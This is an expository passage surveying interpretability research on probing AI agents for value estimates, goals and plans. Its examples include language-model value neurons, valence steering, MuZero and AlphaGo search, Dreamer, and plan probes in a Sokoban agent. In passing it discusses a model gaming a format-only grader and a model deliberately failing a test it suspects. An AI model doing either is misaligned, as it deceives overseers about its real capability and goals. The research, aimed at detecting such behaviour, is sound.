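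Training the probe on labels solves this problem but weakens the conclusion. In Pong, the ball's position and direction largely determine who will win the point. A probe can learn to combine them into a good approximation of the critic's estimate even if the policy network never combines them itself.

This was an early exploration, and Dumas and colleagues list many things they left undone. They did not calculate how closely their probes matched the critic's output or the true returns. The critic was also a poor standard, because it rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the agent. The symmetry exists only in games where two players have opposite interests, so it is absent from CoinRun and most uses of language models.

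### Value neurons in language models

Xu and colleagues studied language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a half-finished answer is the probability that the model will get the question right.

Their probe is a two-layer network that estimates that probability from the activations of one layer of the model. It learns by temporal differences, as the corridor agent did. Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe trained directly on the final reward could rely on fixed features of the question.

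Xu and colleagues call each coordinate of the activations a neuron. To find which neurons the probe needs, they ranked them by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe, removed the lowest-ranked ones and tested the probe again. It predicted about as well with fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons as with all of them. They call this small set the value neurons. The set is sufficient for the probe, but the discarded neurons may hold the same information.

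The prediction was only moderately accurate. In the main test, the probe read the model's activations after the question but before the first word of the answer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, using the best amount of pruning in each case. A probe on the full activations averaged 0.60, and the model's own stated confidence averaged 0.52. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. At the end of a finished answer, when all the model's reasoning is available, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

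Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond when the chances of success change. They split each answer into paragraphs, had the model complete it several times from each break, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. The temporal-difference error is the discounted value after a paragraph minus the value before it. They trained a second probe to predict this error, and a small set of neurons was again enough to predict it. These are called "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. In the examples shown, one of them peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

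This probe only had to handle paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, and even then its rank correlation with the true error averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model. Still, using it to pick the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step raised the average score of three models on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to 72.3 per cent, from 66.1 per cent with random selection.

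Both names are analogies to the brain, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has neurons whose purpose is to encode value. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) dispute that it does, though they accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value.

### Deleting the value neurons

To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model depends on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across the four layers they tested. It was 74.6 per cent when they instead zeroed the same number of random neurons, and 76.4 per cent when they zeroed neurons that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next token.

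They then deleted the value neurons in layer 2 and compared different kinds of task:

| Test | Kind of task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

The model lost much of its ability to reason but could still recall facts, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. A simpler possibility is that the deletion made every step slightly less reliable. If it spoiled one step in a hundred, a solution with 100 steps would survive only 37 per cent of the time, while a one-step answer would survive 99 per cent of the time. Deletion also did the least harm to mathematics in layer 2. In layer 5 it cut accuracy to 1.2 per cent, which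 looks more like general damage to the model than the loss of a value estimate.

Xu and colleagues name two other possible confounds. Probes trained on different samples of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and setting a large activation to zero disturbs the model more than setting a small one to zero. They compared the value neurons with four kinds of unusual weights and activations identified in earlier research, and none of these reduced accuracy on MATH500 below 65.8 per cent. They still describe the deletion results as preliminary and leave both confounds open, although they treat the link to reward as confirmed in the paper's conclusion.

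### Correctness, reward and goals

Suppose the probe does read something the model represents. It could be the chance that the answer is correct, the reward the model expects, or progress towards whatever the model is trying to bring about. The three are easy to confuse because they often go together. They come apart if, for example, a flawed grader checks only the format of an answer and the model has learned to exploit this:

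| Situation | Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward | What the model is trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, accurate grader | High | High | Answer correctly |
| Hard question, accurate grader | Low | Low | Answer correctly |
| Hard question, grader that checks only the format | Low | High | Satisfy the grader |

Neither a probe for correctness nor a probe for expected reward would identify the goal. The first would give a low reading for both hard questions, so it could not distinguish an honest attempt from reward hacking. The second would separate those two cases but give the same high reading for the easy question and the exploited grader.

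Xu and colleagues chose correct answers as the reward for their probe, so it tests for a predictor of correct answers whatever the model's goal, even if the model is trying to fail. They also found signs that the value neurons do not originate in reinforcement learning. They trained probes on a base model, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and on two models derived from it. When each probe kept only its top 1 per cent of neurons, the base model shared about 44 per cent of them with each derived model, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. The base model's neurons cannot have learned to predict a reward from a stage it had not gone through. Reinforcement learning could have given them a new role later, but the overlap alone does not show that it did.

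Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a mismatch between a model's internal value estimate and its behaviour might reveal that the model is acting differently because it suspects a test. This method would need a probe for something other than correctness, since a model that deliberately fails a test would correctly expect its answer to be wrong.

### Decodable, necessary and used

A probe may be able to read a quantity from a network even if that quantity has no effect on what the network does. For example, a simple policy might have three internal numbers, d, v and b. d is 1 if the reward lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, v is an accurate value estimate, and b is 10 in easy situations and 9 in hard ones. The policy goes right if d × b is positive, goes left if it is negative, and picks at random if it is 0.

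A probe could read the value perfectly from v, but deleting v would change nothing because the policy never uses it. A probe could also read the difficulty from b, and deleting b would make the agent choose at random. But the policy only needs b to be positive, so the difference between 9 and 10 never affects an action. The two results for b therefore don't show that the agent relies on its sense of how difficult the situation is.

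A more informative test is to change b from 9 to 10 and see whether the agent behaves as it would in an easier situation. If a language model does contain an estimate of its success, raising that estimate partway through a solution might make the model less likely to check its work. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of test to future research.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, intervened on a related quantity in Llama 3 70B, which had to learn three tasks from examples in its prompt. Some of the model's internal features tracked temporal-difference errors, and manipulating them changed its behaviour. This is better evidence that a model uses such a signal. However, the rewards were those of the tasks in the prompt, so the features need not reflect any goal the model has outside those tasks.

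### Choices that follow hidden valence

Valence means how good or bad a state is. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether it can influence a model's choices without leaving a trace in the text. They collected short first-person passages about four positive states, such as relief, and four negative ones, such as dread. For each of seven models, they averaged the activations over the positive passages and subtracted the average over the negative ones. They also removed patterns prominent in neutral text. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations, which researchers call steering, makes its writing more positive, and subtracting it makes the writing more negative.

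The main experiment uses two places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0. The model visits each place six times and writes a few sentences per visit, with no steering. Berg and Kaiser then run the finished transcript through the model again, steering the model only while it processes the visits to one zone. They switch the steering off before asking the model which zone it would like to continue in.

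As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce the next token. The transcript is identical with and without steering, so any difference in the choice must come from these stored results.

Berg and Kaiser measured the effect as a change in

log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

In one session with the model OLMo-2-32B, this margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering. The odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model would have named the same zone either way, so the measure can detect effects too small to change the answer.

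Over 160 sessions, the average margin for this model rose steadily as the steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive. The effect also grew with the number of steered visits. In the three models tested with weaker steering, the effect was still detectable at 1/32 of full strength.

Several controls help to show that valence was responsible:

- Steering of the same strength in 24 random directions had much smaller effects on OLMo-2-32B, centred near zero.
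- Vectors for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects than valence in the five models with a clear valence effect.
- Asking which zone the model would avoid, instead of where it would continue, reversed the effect in those models. A general tendency to name the steered zone would not have reversed.
- In most models, steering barely affected how accurately they could repeat the passages, so they had not simply lost track of what they had written.

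Only Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no clear effect on the original question. When Berg and Kaiser combined the answers to both questions, in all seven models valence had a larger effect than any random direction. In Qwen3-32B, though, the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding a zone, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the strongest doses.

In another experiment, the models wrote their passages with the steering on, so positive steering made one zone sound more pleasant. When the models reprocessed these passages with the steering reversed, they could avoid the zone they had described more favourably. Anyone predicting that choice from the transcript would have picked the wrong zone.

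The valence seems to attach to the place. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them affected the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models. The steering also affected the model's prediction of where a person who had never been to either zone would go. In this respect, the hidden state resembles the value function V, which assigns a value to a state and not to a particular visit.

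It is still not an estimate of future reward, because the zones offered no reward and the vector came from passages about things like simmering soup and full inboxes. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) may link such vectors to reward. According to Berg and Kaiser, the paper extracted vectors from rewarded and punished behaviour in a neutral task and found that these lined up with positive and negative emotion concepts. The vectors also tracked progress towards the goal and affected whether the model backtracked.

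The hidden state that Berg and Kaiser created did change the choice, so Premise 3 holds for valence in a limited sense. However, they induced that state by steering, and the choice was between meaningless labels. It is still unknown whether valence that arises without steering has a similar influence on choices between real tasks.

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool for cancelling the steering. The model used it on about 35 per cent of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random steering. In one turn, it both used the tool and wrote that it had no personal experiences. This part of the study did not separate the influence of hidden states from that of the text, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

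Finally, they repeated the transcript experiment at four stages of OLMo's training. Hidden valence had almost no effect on the base model's choices and only a small effect after the model had learned to imitate example answers. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vector hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the base and final models, where 1 means the same direction. An investigator could have found nearly the same vector in the base model, when it had little influence on the model's choices.

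## Planners that search with an explicit world model

Some agents choose by predicting what each possible action would lead to and comparing the predictions. The program specifies which predictions the choice depends on, so nobody has to search the agent's network for a hidden estimate. Premise 3, that the estimate someone reads out is the one that produces the choice, should therefore be easiest to satisfy for these agents.

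Ngo and colleagues use a program called PlaNet as their example of such a planner. Before every action, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences and uses its transition model to predict the states that each would lead to. For each sequence, it adds up the rewards that its reward model predicts for those states, then uses the totals to refine the sequences.

### One bad choice, two possible errors

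Suppose a robot has to carry a box of glasses to a table. It can go over a step, which takes 1 minute and breaks the glasses, or up a ramp, which takes 3 minutes and keeps them intact. Its designers want to give 10 points if the glasses arrive intact and subtract 1 point per minute. The table shows what three planners predict for each route, with their scores.

| Planner | Over the step | Up the ramp |
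|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 minute, broken: −1 | 3 minutes, intact: 7 |
| Wrong forecast | 1 minute, intact: 9 | 3 minutes, intact: 7 |
| Wrong score | 1 minute, broken: 9 | 3 minutes, intact: 7 |

The second planner has the right scoring rule, but its transition model doesn't predict that the glasses will break. The third planner predicts the breakage, but its reward model gives 10 points for any box that arrives. Both go over the step and value the two routes at 9 and 7, so the predicted state of the glasses distinguishes them, but their choices and totals do not.

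Someone who could see only the choices might try to tell the planners apart by letting both learn from the trip. The planner with the wrong forecast would correct it and take the ramp next time, while the other would have nothing to correct. But this test breaks a box of glasses, which reading the predictions beforehand would avoid.

The two errors also need different repairs. A better transition model would fix the second planner but not the third. It can even do harm, as Ngo and colleagues point out for planners with a biased reward model. Suppose a fourth planner scores any arriving box at 10 and also wrongly predicts that the step will take 5 minutes. It values the step at 5 and the ramp at 7, so it takes the ramp and the glasses survive. If engineers correct the forecast to 1 minute, the value of the step rises to 9 and the robot breaks the glasses. The more accurate world model has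 lowered the result from 7 to −1 by the designers' scoring.

A transition model alone would not reveal the faulty score. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) counts the separation of knowledge about how the world works from the goal as a strength of world models, because an agent can then reuse that knowledge for new tasks. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that world models in reinforcement learning often also include a reward predictor. Only the reward predictor can show what the planner is working towards. But it assigns numbers to predicted states, and Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear which representations PlaNet has learned.

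### Why this action and not that one?

Classical planners avoid the problem of unclear representations because people write their models by hand. The model lists the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, usually with the lowest total cost. All of its preferences come from the written model, so an explanation can identify the exact line responsible for a choice.

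People who question such a plan usually have an alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 were about why the plan did one thing instead of another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a certain action at all. Another 35 were about why it used one action in a given state rather than another.

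Krarup and colleagues answer by turning the user's alternative into a constraint. The planner solves the problem again under that constraint. The user compares the two plans and can then ask about the new one. If someone asked the robot's planner why it did not use the ramp, it would plan a route up the ramp and report a score of 7 against 9. Both faulty planners would give this answer, and it would be true of both. The user would still have to look at the predicted state of the glasses to identify the error. The method also assumes that the user and the planner share a goal, so it is better suited to finding disagreements about constraints and preferences.

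*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats a puzzling plan as a sign that the user's model of the task differs from the planner's. An explanation is a set of changes to the user's model that brings the plan closer to being the best one. A complete explanation makes it the best one, and the later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) includes that condition in its definition.

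Their example is a robot called Fetch, which may topple over if it moves without tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To carry a block somewhere else, it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. A user who doesn't know this would leave out tucking the arm. The program starts from the user's model and searches through possible corrections, one change at a time, until the robot's plan is the best one that works. Here the only correction needed is that moving requires a tucked arm.

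A later correction can undo the shortest explanation. Moving also requires a lowered torso, and the robot's tucking action lowers it automatically. A user who later learned only that the torso must be lowered would think the plan fails, because in their model tucking affects only the arm. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it in this way. Adding that tucking lowers the torso would make the explanation in this example monotonic.

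The permitted corrections include the goal and the costs of actions, so reconciliation can in principle expose a wrong objective, but a short explanation may leave it out. Suppose the robot with the glasses wrongly predicts that they will survive the step, and its objective wrongly gives full marks even if they break. The user expects it to take the ramp. Adding either fact about the robot to the user's model would make the step look best, so either would count as a shortest complete explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that such ties occur and that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently. A user who heard only about the prediction would correct it, and the robot would still go over the step.

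Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the program already has the user's model, in the same format as its own, and that the user can plan as well as the program. Neither assumption is likely to be true when the user is trying to understand a learned planner.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

Go has far too many continuations to examine them all, so DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search. A policy network proposed moves, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from the positions they led to.

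The rule that MuZero uses, largely inherited from AlphaZero, shows how the two kinds of network share control of a search. According to He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, each simulation follows the action with the largest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and N is the total for all actions. The factor c is about 1.25 in small searches. Suppose that 100 simulations have gone through a position and two moves both have an estimated value of 0.5. The policy network gave the first a probability of 0.9, and 99 simulations have tried it. It gave the second 0.01, and one simulation has tried it. The first move scores 0.5 + 0.11 = 0.61 and the second 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56, so the search returns to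 the first.

Sharing control this way allows an error the robot example left out. A planner can have sound scores and accurate forecasts for everything it examines and still choose badly because it barely examined the reply that matters.

AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and lost only the fourth. Commentators singled out Lee's move 78 in that game as brilliant, and AlphaGo's answer at move 79 was a mistake. NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the program thought it was doing well and did not realise its error until move 87. He then clarified that he meant only the output of the value network, which had been around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

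This pattern points to a forecasting error. The 70 per cent estimate may have been reasonable if Lee's move still had a good answer. But the estimate should have fallen once AlphaGo played the wrong answer, and it did so only several moves later.

A high estimate during a losing game doesn't by itself rule out a wrong goal. For example, a value network that had learned to count captured stones might give a high estimate while the program was losing. The later collapse in the estimate is better evidence against a wrong goal, because it suggests that the network was tracking the chance of winning but had estimated it wrongly. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

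DeepMind's accounts fit this reading but do not fully establish it. The match report by Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, also puts the mistake at move 79 but gives no win probabilities. After the game, Hassabis said that the team was not yet sure what had happened, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. beSUCCESS quotes David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying that the program improves by playing against itself. Move 78 may have led to positions that rarely came up in those games. We cannot tell from the two published figures whether the value network misjudged the positions it evaluated or the search explored Lee's best replies too little.

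The estimate would have reassured anyone watching it during the game just when the agent was making a mistake. Because the estimate was part of the choice, as premise 3 requires, it contained the same mistake.

### What MuZero's imagined states show

MuZero searches over hidden states that need not represent board positions, unlike AlphaGo, which searched only positions that could occur on a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues aimed for value equivalence, meaning that a sequence of actions starting from the same real state should earn the same total reward in the model as in reality.

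Value equivalence makes it harder to separate the two errors in the robot example. If training gives 10 points for any box that arrives, a model that predicts only the time of arrival will predict every reward correctly, and it doesn't need to represent the glasses to do so. Someone inspecting its imagined future could not see whether the glasses break, and so could not tell that the planner would choose a plan that breaks them. The hidden state leaves out details that don't affect the reward, and these may be the details a safety inspector wants to know.

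Predicted rewards still help if someone compares them with the rewards the planner receives. A planner that expects a reward of 9 and receives −1 has made a wrong forecast, but if it receives the 9 it expected and its owners dislike the result, the reward is faulty. But the comparison comes after the damage. It also can't settle cases of goal misgeneralization, because a reward predicted from the wrong thing fails to arrive, just as it does when the planner predicts the wrong state. In PlaNet, an investigator could check whether the predicted state was right and only the reward predicted for it was wrong. That check is harder in MuZero, because a single network produces both the next hidden state and the reward, and nobody has labelled the hidden state.

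To find out what the hidden states contain, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small versions of MuZero to drive a car up a hill. They then encoded a successful run in two ways. In one, the network encoded every real observation. In the other, it encoded only the first, and the model predicted the later hidden states from the actions. The two paths should have matched, but they ended up in different regions of the hidden space, and the same thing happened in repeated experiments. A probe trained on encodings of real observations might therefore be inaccurate on predicted states.

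Another option is to train a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) did this for 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures deteriorated sooner, especially for small moving objects.

These pictures can omit information the agent has, and they can show positions that could never occur. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from the encoding of the current screen, yet the agent averaged 359 points, so it almost certainly had some information about the ball. A ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues decoded a whole search tree and found impossible positions, including a stone placed on an occupied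 point and moves made after the game was over. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The value estimate still favoured Black, and in further tests such estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

MuZero can play well with a faulty model partly because its search averages many value estimates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if the true value is 0.5, estimates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 average to exactly 0.5. Guei and colleagues found such cancellation in Go. In Pong, the errors tended to be in the same direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, but they stayed bounded. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once searches used thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up in the deeper branches.

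MuZero chooses moves using its predicted rewards, values and move probabilities, not the decoded pictures. The hidden states affect the choice through these predictions. Adding a decoder also changes the agent, because training then favors hidden states that retain the information needed to produce the pictures. Playing strength changed little overall, but an ordinary MuZero agent might keep less of the screen in its hidden states than the pictures suggest.

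The model is also least reliable for the alternatives that people ask about. Jinke He and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and Breakout, then compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for many sequences of actions. The errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. They then removed the policy network's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random play in the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the policy network also helps by keeping the search where the model is more accurate.

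A MuZero agent may reject action B because of its model's forecast for B, even if that forecast is badly wrong. The forecast would then help explain the choice, but it would not be useful for judging whether B would have been better. The forecast may also have played almost no part, because the policy network gave B such a low probability that the search barely tried it. The number of simulations that went through B would help to distinguish these cases.

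### Imagined futures that train a policy

Dreamer agents have a world model much like PlaNet's but use it for training rather than to search for actions. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, list the parts of the third version, DreamerV3. One part summarises the history so far, and another encodes the current image in the light of that history. Others predict the next encoding, the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder turns encodings into images. The agent trains an actor and a critic on futures that the model generates. The actor then chooses each action directly from the current encoding.

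Dreamer's imagined futures can be watched as a video, but they influence the policy only during training, so they don't explain how a finished agent chooses its actions. If someone altered the finished agent's reward predictor to give 10 points for broken glasses, the agent would behave as before, whereas PlaNet would change its route at once. After training, only the parts of the world model that produce the current encoding still affect Dreamer's actions.

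The imagined futures can still show what the policy learned from. If the reward predictor scored imagined arrivals with broken glasses highly throughout training, we would have good reason to expect a policy that breaks glasses. In a new situation, however, the policy and the reward predictor may generalise differently, as the actor and critic did in CoinRun. We could not then infer what the policy will do from what the predictor rewards.

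Singh and colleagues used DreamerV3 to work out what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what the user wanted. They added a reverse world model, trained on the same experience in reverse order with the rewards removed. Given an action and the resulting state, this model generates a picture of the state that came before. If a user expected the agent to use the stove, for example, the picture would show a situation in which using the stove would have been the next step.

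Seventy people took part in a test of the pictures. In a simple two-dimensional world, an agent tried to make coffee by an invented recipe and failed because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt, and 37 also saw the generated pictures. All 70 then chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly. Those who saw the pictures were right 65 per cent of the time, and the others 27 per cent. When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, the figures were only 27 and 3 per cent.

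The pictures clearly helped, but it's less certain that they helped by revealing the agent's expectations. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen so that it would fail when something moved. A generated picture may have helped mainly by showing the original layout, which an old screenshot could also have done. The reverse model does not use the policy when it generates a picture. The study also did not directly test whether users could correct the agent by changing the world to match the picture.

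It also did not test whether people could identify the agent's goal. Suppose someone moves the stove and the agent walks to where it used to be. The agent may be trying to reach the stove but have a wrong forecast of where it is, or it may have learned to seek that corner of the kitchen whether or not the stove is there. The generated picture would show the stove in its old place in both cases.

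## Plans inside networks that have no explicit planner

PlaNet and MuZero plan because their programs contain a search. Some networks have no built-in search but still learn something that works like a plan. The agent represents a sequence of future actions before acting, and this sequence influences its next action. Such a plan is both a forecast of what the agent will do and a commitment, because the agent goes on to carry it out. Reading the plan would therefore show both what the agent expects and what it is about to choose.

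It is hard to tell whether a network has a plan or just activations that happen to predict its moves. If a corridor leaves only one way to go, a probe can predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations even if the network never works them out. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. The agent must form plans, which means representing future actions or their effects. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, for example by dropping a route that turns out to be blocked. The plans must also influence what it does.

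### A Sokoban player

Bush and colleagues applied this test to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve.

The agent is model-free, meaning it has no explicit world model. Its network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and carries them over from one move to the next. The network updates all three layers three times before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this type solve more levels if they get extra time before the first move, which suggested planning but did not prove it.

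Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Nobody can fill in these labels until the episode is over, so a probe that gets them right is predicting the agent's behaviour. The probes were linear, trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others. Each probe saw only the network's 32 numbers for one square in one layer. Similar probes trained on the board itself provided a baseline for how much could be predicted without the network, and the network probes did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the board-only probes a good deal but the network probes very little, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

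When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because something was in the way. It also sometimes reassigned boxes to different targets. These pictures are the main evidence for the second condition, evaluation, but they are only examples. In a more systematic test, the researchers made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, and the decoded plans matched its later behaviour increasingly well as it waited.

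To test the third condition, they edited the plan. A probe has a vector w for each label, and adding w to a square's activations g pushes the network towards that label:

g′ = g + w

They built levels with a short route and a long one, marked the short route "never", and added an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent had to walk to the boxes in one set of levels and push a box to a target in the other. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with vectors from untrained probes as a control.

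| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These results support premise 3, because editing the decoded plan changed what the agent did. The controls worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route sometimes diverts the agent from it, but the trained vectors always did much better. There were 200 levels of each type, but they were rotations and reflections of 25 handmade ones.

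### Probes that predict and probes that control

The results looked different on hard levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network with the same design and probed it for several features of its plan. They then edited the activations to change each probe's output and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts, out of 100. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked, because the agent often resisted pushes that would have ruined the level.

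| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed, average (%) | Action changed, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box has nearly as high an F1 score as the probe for box directions, but editing along the next-box probe changes the action about a ninth as often. This is the clearest evidence so far that a probe can predict an agent's behaviour without providing a way to control it.

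A probe can predict an agent's plan well but be a poor tool for changing it, because training fits the probe to whatever correlates with the label. Suppose one number in the network, u, determines the action, and another, c, is a cleaner copy of u that nothing later in the network uses. Training might produce a probe whose reading is 0.1u + 0.9c. The smallest edit that raises this reading by 1 adds 1.10 to c and only 0.12 to u. The edit therefore changes the plan indicated by the probe but has little effect on what the agent does.

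Something like this seems to have happened in Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the same network by hand. Each channel holds one number per square. They found that 59 channels hold pieces of routes. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. They say that the earlier probes had mixed these channels with others that were only correlated with the plan. Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent using the probe. For box movement, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent.

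They also explain that agent movement still scores lower because those channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included both kinds of move. This may also be why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's route so reliably, since in their levels it had to walk some way before reaching any boxes. An effect that is weak on average can therefore be strong in the situations where that part of the plan matters.

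### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque and colleagues read the channels directly to trace how the network forms a plan. Its weights first activate a few squares next to each box and target. Other weights then copy this activation from square to square along the direction of travel, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. These weights in effect encode where a push leads, which is part of a world model, although nobody explicitly trained the network to learn one.

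Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route that has hit a dead end and erase it, so an alternative can take over. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. These effects are better evidence of evaluation than the drawings of routes, because they can be tested. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the neighbouring piece of the plan survived in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in those for imminent ones. In one level, the network then tried to plan a route through a wall.

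The agent relies heavily on the route channels to solve levels. Wiping their memory of earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic estimates value by counting the active squares in the route. If so, this network's actor and critic use the same plan, which nobody has shown for the CoinRun agents.

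A plan can also explain behaviour that looks like a fault. The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 per step, to gain time to finish its plan. Someone who saw only its choices could think it was lost. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent's plans were much worse than usual at the start of these circles, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 at similar moments in other episodes, and that they improved faster than usual during them. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

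### A language model's map

Language models write out much of their reasoning, but they may also hold maps and plans in their activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes towards a goal. The model saw the whole maze as text, reasoned, and gave one move at a time.

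A small network trained to predict what was in each cell from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates labelled around 70 per cent of cells correctly. The resulting maps are blurred. They usually include the agent and the goal, but often mark several neighbouring cells as well, and they are poor on walls. Even in the largest mazes, the most likely position was on average less than two cells from the true one. A linear probe reached only 39 per cent in mazes where the small network reached 76, so the small network may be computing some of the answer itself rather than just reading it from the activations.

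A second decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, while the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Longer sequences were slightly easier to decode before the reasoning, when the first five moves were all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to selecting its next action. An investigator would therefore do better to look for the destination before the reasoning and for the next move after it.

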